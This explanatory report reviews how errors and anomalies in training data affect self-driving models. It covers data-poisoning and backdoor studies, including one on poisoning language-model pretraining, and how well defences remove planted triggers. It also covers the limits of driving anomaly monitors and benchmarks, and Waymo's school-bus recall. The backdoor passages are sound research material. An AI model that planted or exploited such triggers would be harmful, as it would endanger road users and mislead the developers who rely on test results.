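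Recordings of drivers giving way in the rain would directly counteract the error. Poisoning experiments usually leave out such examples, so nearly every training example with the trigger shows the wrong behaviour. The experiments' results on "clean data" therefore do not show how well a developer could correct an error by collecting good examples of the same situation.

### How planted anomalies differ from accidental ones

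Planted examples are unusually easy to learn because hundreds of them pair the same wrong answer with a cue that rarely appears elsewhere. Natural errors are often less consistent. One driver misses a stop sign because of low sun, another because of a phone, and many others stop correctly at the same place. The poisoning results are therefore a poor guide to how often a few scattered mistakes would cause a failure. If *BadDreamer* had removed the rider from the label in only half of the clips that showed one, the model would probably have learned a much weaker error.

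The results are more relevant to natural errors that follow a rule. Some Tesla labellers told Business Insider that they ignored "No Turn on Red" signs on instruction. If they did, they made the same error whenever this distinctive sign appeared. Annotators who regularly overlook pedestrians behind parked vans also make a consistent error, although the cue is harder to recognise. Errors like these could teach a model a wrong response without any attacker.

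Ordinary objects can serve as triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) found public image collections in which pairs of objects already appeared together. When the researchers changed some of these pictures' labels, models learned to misclassify images that contained the second object. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that some associations need no change to the data. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a model trained on ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball".

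Models can also learn planted errors faster than accidental ones. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), poisoned examples often reach a low loss early, because the trigger makes the false label easy to predict. Scattered accidental errors take longer to fit, as in the random-label experiments. A search for high losses, like the one Penquitt and colleagues tested on street images, could therefore miss hundreds of planted examples.

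### Defences and their limits

Some defences use this early drop in loss. One method described in the survey sets aside the examples with the lowest losses early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. In its developers' tests, the resulting models behaved like models trained on clean data.

A later attack partly overcame this defence. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) poisoned 50 to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 92% to 98% of images with the trigger. The method based on early losses reduced this to 27% to 35%, and two other standard defences reduced it to 19% to 31%. A car that failed to respond to even 19% of a certain kind of rider would still be dangerous.

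Further training on clean data has had mixed results. In the language-model study, the planted behaviour faded slowly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that instruction training left about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. That poison shifted the models' general preferences instead of depending on a hidden trigger, so ordinary training examples could probably correct it more directly.

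Cleaning up a poisoned robot-arm model was harder. After 5,000 further training steps on clean demonstrations, the arm still completed the planted task 73.4% of the time, down from 86.4%. Compressing the camera images reduced the rate to 75.2%, and blurring them reduced it to 72.6%. All three measures also made the arm worse at its normal tasks, which may explain part of the decrease.

Detectors are harder to defend than image classifiers. According to *ODPure* (2026), an attack on a classifier usually causes only a wrong class, whereas an attack on a detector can also make objects disappear or create false ones. A defence that looks for suspicious boxes in the detector's output can miss a rider who has disappeared, because there is no box for that rider.

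The most general problem is telling a harmful association from a useful one. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. A defence that removed every strong association with a rare feature could also make a car drive past a road worker's stop sign.

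## Driving monitors trained on data assumed to be normal

Developers can also leave the driving model as it is and add a second network, called a monitor, to detect unfamiliar scenes while the car drives. If the monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, stop or hand control to a person. The monitors described here learn only from ordinary driving, so developers don't have to collect examples of every hazard. But this approach assumes that the training data contain no anomalies, which is hard to check.

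### How a monitor sets its alarm

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from that list. The list is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to learn regularities, such as where the road edge and the sky usually are.

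Training on images of ordinary driving lowers the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j - x'_j)^2$$

Here x<sub>j</sub> is one colour value of one pixel in the original image, x'<sub>j</sub> is the corresponding value in the rebuilt image, and N is the number of such values. An unfamiliar scene should give a larger error because the network has not learned to rebuild it. Other monitors predict the next image from the previous ones and compare the prediction with the image the camera records.

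To set a threshold, SelfOracle calculates the error for every training image and fits a gamma distribution to the errors. This is a smooth curve suited to positive values with a long upper tail. The developer picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the error that only a fraction ε of the fitted distribution exceeds. For one of the autoencoders, the fitted distribution has a mean of about 0.038, and the threshold is about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.

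While the car is driving, SelfOracle compares the average error of the last few images with the threshold, so that a single odd frame does not set off the alarm.

### SelfOracle in simulated bad weather

Stocco and colleagues tested the monitor in Udacity's simulator. They recorded their own driving on three tracks in sunshine and trained three driving models to copy their steering. They then ran 72 simulations, most of them with rain, snow, fog or changing daylight, in which the cars often crashed or left the road. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the failure.

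The results below are for the type of autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting.

| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its results table lists the rate as 4.6%. In the changed conditions, about seven in ten alarms at the 5% setting were false.

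Predictions became only slightly less accurate when the researchers required them up to six seconds in advance. They urge caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened gradually and the images were already unusual well before a crash, whereas a child running into the road would give no such warning.

The threshold mattered as much as the network. A version that predicted the next image was about as good as the best autoencoder at giving dangerous moments higher errors than safe ones. But when its threshold was set to raise alarms about 5% of the time in normal conditions, it predicted only 10% of failures. The threshold was too high, and the monitor raised almost no alarms in normal conditions. Contamination is an unlikely cause, because the researchers had recorded the training data themselves in good conditions, but it can raise a threshold in the same way.

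### How unnoticed anomalies defeat a monitor

Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, argue that large collections of road recordings will contain unlabelled anomalies, and that a network that learns to reconstruct or predict these anomalies no longer treats them as unusual. They do not measure this effect.

The mechanism resembles the memorisation of rare labels. A badly rebuilt image has a high error, so training adjusts the network to rebuild it better. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dogs on the street, which many tests treat as anomalies. Dogs typically appear in the training data too, but without labels, like many of the road users in KITTI. A network that has learned to rebuild dogs may not raise an alarm when one appears on the road.

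Unnoticed anomalies can also raise the monitor's error threshold, even if the network never learns to rebuild them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clips of supposedly normal driving, and the 200 with the highest errors are unnoticed anomalies. If the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1%, the monitor flags 100 of the anomalies and passes the other 100 as normal. On the road, it would miss about half of similar anomalies.

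If the developer had removed the 200 anomalies first, the top 1% would have been 98 of the 9,800 ordinary clips. The threshold would then have been low enough to catch all 200 anomalies.

More generally, let c be the share of anomalies in the training data and ε the share of clips that the threshold flags. If the anomalies have the highest errors and c is larger than ε, the share of anomalies that pass is:

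$$\text{missed} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{c}$$

| Share of clips flagged | Anomalies flagged | Anomalies passed as normal | Ordinary clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 200 | 0 | 300 |

At the 1% setting, the monitor flags no ordinary clips, which is a sign that the threshold is too high, though a developer could mistake it for excellent performance. Flagging 5% would catch every anomaly but would also raise false alarms on about 3% of ordinary clips. To choose that setting, the developer would have to suspect that the data were contaminated.

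A lower threshold does not help much once the network has learned the anomalies. Suppose it reconstructs 150 of the 200 anomalies as accurately as it reconstructs ordinary clips. Flagging the 1% of clips with the highest reconstruction error then misses about 149 anomalies, and flagging the top 5% still misses about 143.

### Ways to limit the damage

SelfOracle fits a curve to all the errors, which makes its threshold harder to distort than one set by counting off the top 1%. Suppose 2% of the images used to fit the curve described above were anomalies, each with an error of 0.12. Refitting the curve would raise the 1% threshold from about 0.065 to 0.075. Those anomalies would still set off the alarm, but milder ones with errors between about 0.065 and 0.075 no longer would.

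A related precaution is to use statistics that a few extreme values barely change. *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues, 2024) scales each pixel's error by the median and the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. In the example with errors of 0.12, the anomalies would increase the standard deviation by about half but move the median only to the 51st percentile of the ordinary errors.

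Their monitor also includes memory modules, which store typical patterns of movement and use them to rebuild new input. The modules are meant to make the network worse at rebuilding anything unusual, but if they were trained on contaminated data, they could store the anomalies as well. The researchers trained the monitor on more than 30,000 frames of simulated driving without anomalies, so their results do not show how much contamination it can tolerate.

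Some attempts to improve a monitor could contaminate its training data. In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella tried to reduce SelfOracle's false alarms. Their system collects images that set off the alarm while the driving model seemed confident or the car stayed near the centre of its lane. It adds these images to the normal data, retrains the monitor and calculates a new threshold. They report that this greatly reduced false alarms in the Udacity simulator without weakening detection.

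On real roads, good lane-keeping is weak evidence that an alarm was false. A driving model that has learned to ignore a road worker's stop sign could drive past it in the centre of its lane. The system would then label the scene as normal, and the monitor would become less likely to raise an alarm the next time.

### AnoVox and the definition of normality

The AnoVox benchmark avoids contamination by generating its data in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It defines normality by what the training data contain, in three categories:

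| Category | What the definition covers | What the supplied training data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording car | Vehicle, sensors and driving style | One car model with a choice of four sensor layouts, driven by software |
| Surroundings | Area, weather and time of day | Eight simulated towns at noon and sunset, from clear skies to heavy rain |
| Other road users | Types of road user and how they move | Vehicles and pedestrians from the simulator's library, moved by its standard software |

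The recording car belongs in the definition because its sensors and its driving both affect the monitor's input. Unlike the training data, the test data include 178 unusual objects, such as an ape, an old television and a statue, and scenes in which the car ahead brakes unusually hard.

The definition is precise but does not always match common sense. For instance, the training data include no night driving, so a night scene would count as abnormal.

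Even simulated data needed some cleaning. CARLA's software drivers are imperfect, and Bogdoll and colleagues removed training scenarios in which other vehicles braked sharply. Otherwise, the monitor could have learned to treat sharp braking as normal, when it later had to detect it as an anomaly. Such scenarios are easy to find because a simulator records every vehicle's exact movements, but someone still has to think of looking for them.

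Anomalies were hard to detect even with clean training data. The AnoVox team trained two existing detectors on 2,975 normal frames and measured how often an anomaly scored higher than normal data, where guessing gives 50%. The camera detector reached 57% and the lidar detector 43%. Part of the difficulty came from scoring the results in half-metre cubes of space instead of scoring the sensor data directly, which gave better results. The lidar detector normally trains on data that include some unknown objects. Without them, it could not give useful warnings, and it classified most of a cow as a car.

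Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues tested their video monitor on AnoVox's sudden-braking scenes. On the same kind of measure, applied to whole frames, it scored about 67% with vehicle boxes from a detector and 79% to 81% with the true boxes from the simulator. The monitor ignores everything outside the boxes, so a vehicle that the detector misses cannot set off an alarm.

Some detectors do well at the simpler task of recognising that an image contains an unusual object. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) trained eight detectors on normal AnoVox images. Most of these compare features that an existing vision network extracts, instead of rebuilding the image. The best scored 0.97 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct.

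Locating the anomaly was harder than detecting it. The best average precision for marking the right pixels was 0.68, and one detector with a detection F1 of 0.97 had an average precision of only 0.09. Genilotti and colleagues calculated the F1 scores using the threshold that worked best on the test images, but a developer has to set the threshold before the car meets any of the anomalies.

### Why road recordings offer no such guarantee

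Developers can keep anomalies such as apes out of simulated training data, but they cannot guarantee that recordings from public roads contain none. The AnoVox paper calls it infeasible to collect large amounts of real data without anomalies, because they would certainly occur in recordings from a whole fleet. However, simulated images differ from real ones, so a monitor trained only on simulated data may treat an ordinary street as unfamiliar.

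Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors in Autonomous Driving*, used real dashcam videos of accidents. Their monitor has three parts that check the whole scene, the relative movement of pairs of road users, and each road user's path. They treated the frames before each accident became inevitable as normal data and set the alarm thresholds from the monitor's scores on those frames.

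Using footage from before an accident as normal data is practical because nobody has to check every frame, but that footage may already show unusual driving, such as following too closely or drifting out of the lane. The monitor could learn these warning signs as normal, and they could also raise its thresholds for flagging anomalies.

A monitor that flags unusual scenes cannot detect a wrong response to a familiar one, even if its training data is perfectly clean. If a driving model has learned to roll through stop signs, the reconstruction error stays low because the junction looks ordinary.

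The doctoral dissertation *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) describes another way to find failures, which is to compare two models trained for the same task by different methods and look for cases where they disagree. On real recordings, most of the failures this revealed occurred in situations that seemed normal.

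## The nuScenes benchmark: how routine driving hides failures

A monitor raises its alarm while the car is driving, but researchers try to find failures earlier by testing the driving model on a benchmark, a shared set of recordings with an agreed scoring method. For end-to-end models, they usually chose the nuScenes dataset from Boston and Singapore. Fong and colleagues, who include some of its creators, write that nuScenes never officially supported planning but became a default planning dataset anyway. Most of its driving is routine, so a model can score well and still fail in the rare situations where wrong or missing examples do the most damage.

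### How nuScenes scores a plan

The model receives the data for one moment in a recording and plans where the car should be at six later moments, half a second apart. A program then computes two scores. The first, called the L2 error, is the average straight-line distance between the planned positions and the positions the car really reached:

$$\text{L2} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_t-x_t)^2+(\hat{y}_t-y_t)^2}$$

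Here (x̂<sub>t</sub>, ŷ<sub>t</sub>) is the planned position at step t and (x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>) is the recorded one.

Suppose the recorded driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while the model plans to keep a constant speed. The planned position is 0.25 metres too far forward after half a second and 9 metres too far after three seconds, which gives an L2 error of about 3.8 metres. If the model matched the driver exactly in 19 other scenes, its average error over all 20 would be only 0.19 metres, lower than that of the leading models of 2023.

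The second score is the collision rate. The program places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps the labelled box of a vehicle or pedestrian. Other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the model plans, so nobody brakes or swerves to avoid the car.

Early versions of this check were crude. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that the usual program rounded objects to a grid of half-metre squares, so about 2% of the recorded human paths counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that existing checks kept the box representing the car pointing in its original direction throughout a turn, which hid some collisions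 and created false ones.

Published scores are not always comparable either. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that the official code for the models ST-P3 and VAD computes both scores differently from UniAD's.

### Good scores without seeing the road

Zhai and colleagues trained a small network that received no camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current speed and acceleration (including how fast it was turning), and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Following common practice, the researchers derived the command from the recording. If the car moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds, the command was "turn left", so the input partly revealed where the car would go.

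| Model | Uses cameras | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Zhai and colleagues | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |

The comparison with UniAD is uneven because the scoring differs. VAD had the lower collision rate, but Zhai and colleagues calculated that its lead amounted to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. They called their own network an impractical toy that could not work on a real road.

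The network did well because most of the driving in nuScenes is straight, and when a car is driving straight, its recent motion predicts its next three seconds well. In nearly 70% of the training data, the car's heading stayed within about 11 degrees of straight ahead. Li and colleagues classed 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, and 87% of the samples used for testing came with the command to go straight.

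They also objected to giving a model the car's past positions, because a human driver had produced them. They trained a similar network without these positions, using speed, acceleration, rate of turn and the command. Its L2 error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for a version of VAD with both cameras and the car's motion data. A rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than the 1.25 metres of a VAD model with cameras but no motion data.

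Next, they took the version of VAD that had both inputs and replaced every camera image with a blank one. Its object detection score fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. This version of VAD therefore relied mainly on its speed reading, even when it had the camera images.

These findings date from 2023, and researchers have since changed both the models and the tests. The findings still matter for anomalies in training data, because a score that barely changes when the camera images are blank cannot show whether a model has learned to respond to a road worker's sign.

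### What the averages concealed

Turns reveal much more about a model's failures than routine driving does. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested several models with a single standardised scoring method. RoCA is a training method that compares each new scene with a set of learned reference scenes, each tied to a typical path. The researchers scored the models on the full test set and on 689 samples in which the car had to turn.

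Under this method, the network without cameras had an L2 error of 0.66 metres, more than double its originally published figure. Its collision rate over the full test set was 0.28%, lower than the 0.39% of VAD-T, a small version of VAD. In turns, its rate rose to 1.40%, while VAD-T's stayed at 0.39%. The average over the full test set had therefore made the network without cameras look safer. But the test set had only 689 samples of turns, so these rates correspond to about ten collisions for the network without cameras and three for VAD-T.

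Yasarla and colleagues also reported L2 errors for three uncommon manoeuvres. The table gives them in metres beside the overall averages.

| Model | All driving | Resuming from a stop | Overtaking | Three-point turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| VAD-T with RoCA training | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| SparseDrive-S | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SparseDrive-S with RoCA training | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
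| PARA-Drive | 0.66 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| TOKEN | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.43 |

VAD-T's error when resuming from a stop was nearly twice its overall average. PARA-Drive and SparseDrive-S had almost the same overall error, but PARA-Drive's error in a three-point turn was about twice as large. PARA-Drive also had a lower overall error than TOKEN but a higher error in all three manoeuvres. Averages can hide improvements too. RoCA training reduced SparseDrive-S's overall error by 3% and its error after a stop by 39%.

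A larger L2 error does not always mean worse driving. A model that sets off a second later than the recorded driver builds up a large error without endangering anyone. Collision rates would measure danger more directly, but Yasarla and colleagues left them out for these manoeuvres because they had too few samples.

An average can hide opposite changes in turns and on straight roads. Li and colleagues measured how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. When they blanked the cameras of a version of VAD that already had no motion data, the overall rate barely changed, from 3.82% to 3.81%. The rate in turns roughly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.6%, while the rate on straight roads fell from 3.1% to 1.7% because the model now planned to go straight ahead. (The paper's table seems to have these two column headings swapped, but only this reading fits its text and the overall averages.) The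 L2 error did reveal the damage in this case, rising from 1.25 to 4.33 metres.

A developer who trusts the overall average could also reject a useful change. When Li and colleagues trained a simple planner to recognise map features such as lanes, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

### The arithmetic of a rare failure

Turns make up 13% of the test samples, while many anomalies concern situations that are hundreds of times rarer. If a situation fills a share s of the test clips, and the failure rate within it rises from f<sub>0</sub> to f<sub>1</sub>, the overall failure rate rises by:

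$$\Delta F = s\,(f_1 - f_0)$$

Suppose a situation makes up 0.03% of clips, about the share that Waymo's researchers found for all their rare events together. If a batch of bad examples raises the failure rate in that situation from 5% to 60%, the overall failure rate rises by 0.0003 × 55 = 0.0165 percentage points.

In a test of 100,000 clips, 30 would show the situation, and failures among them would rise from one or two to 18. If the model also fails in 5% of all other clips, its total rises from 5,000 failures to about 5,017. Two random test sets of this size would typically differ by about 100 failures by chance alone.

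The score could even improve if the same retraining also reduced the failure rate in ordinary clips. A drop there from 5% to 4.9% would lower the overall failure rate by about 0.08 percentage points, even though the car would fail 12 times as often in the rare situation. Over the equivalent of a million clips, a fleet would meet that situation 300 times and fail 180 times instead of 15.

nuScenes is much too small to reveal such a change. Li and colleagues scored 5,119 samples, and 0.03% of that is one or two. A dedicated test could be smaller still: with just 20 clips of the situation, failures would rise from about one to about 12. But somebody has to know which situation to test.

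### Test data with the same errors as the training data

Even a dedicated test can miss the failure if its labels are wrong. Suppose a model must choose between stopping and going, and the program counts an error whenever the model's choice differs from the recorded driver's. Let q be the share of test clips in which the driver was wrong, and w the share in which the model is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error rate is:

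$$\text{measured error} = w(1-q) + (1-w)\,q$$

In the invented night-time clips of road workers, 80% of drivers drove through when they should have stopped. If the test clips have the same proportion and error is measured against what the drivers did, a model that always stops has an error of 80%, and a model that always drives through has an error of 20%. The test therefore ranks the dangerous model first. If half the drivers were wrong, both models would have an error of 50%, and the test would rank them equally.

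This is likely when a developer randomly splits one collection of recordings, because both parts then come from the same drivers and annotators. A correct test needs labels from another source.

The nuScenes team deliberately made the training, validation and test sets similar. According to Fong and colleagues, the team tried many ways of dividing the recordings and kept the one that best balanced night, rain and the two cities. All three sets come from the same districts, and Fong and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of validation and test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

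They defend this choice for both planning and detecting road users. A robotaxi that works in a fixed area needs to do well on those streets, and differences between the parts would make rankings partly a matter of luck. When they compared 32 detectors across three datasets, the correlation between validation and test scores was 99.7% for nuScenes and 82.4% for KITTI. This shows that nuScenes rankings are stable, but they would be just as stable if both parts contained the same labelling mistakes.

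The program checks for collisions only with labelled road users, so a plan that runs through a pedestrian whose box is missing counts as safe. If the model's detector has learned to ignore such pedestrians from similar omissions in the training data, this failure will not raise the collision rate.

An error in both the training and test data does not always raise a model's score. In the last three seconds of each 20-second scene, the recording ends before the planned path does. Li and colleagues report that ST-P3 mistakenly filled this gap with positions from other scenes, in both training and testing. The resulting paths had nothing to do with the images, so the model had no pattern to learn and the mistake probably worsened its score. Shared errors raise the score when they follow a pattern the model can learn, such as a habit of rolling through stop signs.

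### The right action for the wrong reason

A model trained on correct labels can also learn a dangerous rule that passes an open-loop test. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in the CARLA simulator. They recorded a software driver that had full information about its surroundings and always obeyed the traffic rules, so the data contained no deliberately bad demonstrations. They collected more than 400 hours of driving in one town, kept 100 after filtering, and used 10 for most of their training. Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and learned to copy the software driver's controls.

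The researchers then let the trained network drive. In each trial, it had a destination and a time limit, and it failed if the car had a significant collision. They tested it on 25 routes at three levels of traffic, in two towns and several kinds of weather. In one typical failure that involved no collision, the car stopped too often and had difficulty setting off again. The researchers called this the inertia problem.

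A stationary car nearly always remains still in the next frame. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording has two frames per second. In 59 of the 60 frames, the right action is to stay put, and only the last shows the driver pulling away. A model with the rule "if the speed is zero, stay put" is right in 98% of these frames without using the traffic light.

In an open-loop test, this model makes one mistake as the light turns green. The next frame comes from the recording, in which the car is already moving, so the model receives a speed above zero and plans normally. When the model controls the car, the speed stays at zero, so the rule applies again and the car never leaves the junction.

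The moment when a car sets off is a rare example of correct behaviour. As with the road-worker clips, a model that does not distinguish red from green learns how often the behaviour appears in the data. Here it learns a 1-in-60 chance of going, and recording more red lights does not change that. Codevilla and colleagues found more generally that extra data could make performance worse. They explain that the variety of situations may not grow as fast as the amount of ordinary driving.

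The model needs the speed input to judge when to accelerate or brake, so removing it is not a simple fix. The researchers instead trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as a second task, which encouraged it to learn visual cues such as free road ahead and the state of the traffic light. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that a method that merely speeds the car up to avoid getting stuck can cause collisions.

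VAD showed a similar dependence in the speed experiment, planning to stay almost still when Li and colleagues set its speed reading to zero and left the images unchanged. But a large error after a stop does not prove that a model has the inertia problem. VAD-T had the largest error when resuming in the *RoCA* comparison, even though *RoCA* lists it as a model that does not use the car's own motion.

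### Newer tests: NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Researchers responded to these problems with new benchmarks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe two of the main ones. NAVSIM still uses recordings in which other road users do not react, but it judges a four-second plan by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the recorded path:

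$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. NC falls if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls if it leaves the drivable area. Because these two terms multiply the rest of the score, a serious failure can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms measure the safety margin before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A plan can therefore get a full score without copying the recorded driver.

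The formula still penalises a car only lightly for failing to set off. A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes no progress scores (5 + 2) / 12, or 58%.

A second version of NAVSIM adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It does not penalise a plan for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it too. This is sensible when the driver crossed a solid line to pass a fallen scooter, but it also means that a model that has learned to roll through stop signs is not penalised in recordings where the driver did the same.

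Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The model drives 220 short routes that cover 44 kinds of situation, and other road users respond to it. For each route, the Driving Score multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty factor for every offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that gets stuck halfway scores at most 50.

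### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Open-loop tests remain popular partly because a developer can run one after every small change to a model, over far more scenes than a simulator could cover in the same time. Wang and colleagues note that a closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per model and gives different results from run to run. Li and colleagues, despite their criticisms of open-loop tests, note that real recordings include complex traffic that is hard to simulate.

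Open-loop tests can also be informative when the models are alike. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo on models that share one design, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together along a predictable curve as data and computing power increased. This relationship did not hold between different designs.

Wang and colleagues compared published L2 errors and Driving Scores for seven models to test how well the two measures agree across designs. UniAD had the lowest L2 error (0.73 metres) but the second-worst Driving Score (37.7), while Hydra-NeXt had an L2 error of 0.92 metres and the best Driving Score (65.9). They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower L2 error always went with a higher Driving Score, but the seven pairs in their table give about −0.14. With so few models, neither value can be distinguished from no correlation.

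NAVSIM's score agreed much better with the Driving Score. Across eight models, their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rankings still differed in places. SafeDrive, for example, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SafeDrive's caution, which earned high safety marks on NAVSIM but brought penalties for slow driving in the closed-loop test. That explanation is uncertain, because they also write that these scores follow a version of the Bench2Drive rules that leaves slow driving out of the Driving Score.

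Of NAVSIM's separate measures, progress correlated most strongly with the Driving Score, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Collisions still matter, but all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding them, so this measure barely separates the models. The few remaining collisions may be the most serious failures, but they have little effect on a ranking based on averages.

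The choice of scenes matters as well as the formula. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, tested the camera-free network on more varied driving than nuScenes contains. The network had the highest L2 error of the models tested and also drove worst, completing 1% of its routes successfully. *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop tests still have some value when the scenes are complex enough, but closed-loop tests remain essential.

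The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores only as supporting evidence. Another recent survey, by Guan and colleagues, similarly recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

Closed-loop scores are averages too, so they can hide rare failures in the same way. In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) classed 11 of Bench2Drive's 44 situations as uncommon and scored them separately. Their model beat earlier ones by 4.77 points overall and by 8.04 points in the uncommon situations. The gain in the other 33 situations would be about 3.7 points, assuming that every situation had the same number of routes and that both comparisons were with the same earlier model.

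## Waymo recalls over school buses and flooded roads

Incidents on public roads show how a car behaves outside a benchmark, but they seldom reveal why it failed. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in US cities, has filed a series of recalls since 2024 over its cars' responses to uncommon situations. Waymo owns the cars, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they can drive. Its filings on school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones and a towed pickup truck describe what the cars did, and some identify a faulty step in the software, but none of the four mentions training data.

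At least five causes could produce the same mistake. The table uses a car that drives past a stopped school bus as an example.

| Possible cause | What went wrong | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong examples | Recorded drivers passed stopped buses, or labels left out the stop arm | The training data, and a model retrained without those examples |
| Too few examples | The data contained few buses in a similar position | A count of similar recordings, and a model retrained with more of them |
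| Planning rule | The software gave another aim priority over staying still | The code, or a log of the decision |
| Map | The stored map was wrong or out of date | The map version in the car |
| Remote staff | A person gave the car a wrong answer | A log of the question and the reply |

### From the first inquiry to the recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. On 17 October 2025, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry after a media report that a Waymo car had not stayed stopped for a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The car approached from a side street and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and along the other side past the stop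 arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, found many more incidents using cameras on its buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents that the district had documented and asked whether Waymo would stop driving at times when students travel, as the district had requested. Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district said that one car had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

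Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the behaviour to two parts of its software that worked badly together:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
3. From this prediction, it wrongly concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
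4. A feature designed to keep Waymo cars out of the way of priority vehicles then made the car move off, although the bus was still loading or unloading.

The feature already existed, but Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed the prediction method and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Engineers identified the problem in October, after the rate of such events had risen. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying still. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

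This account describes a planning rule and a change in prediction. The filing does not specify what Waymo changed in the prediction software. If that software includes a trained network, the change could have involved new training data. The form's separate field for the cause is also blank.

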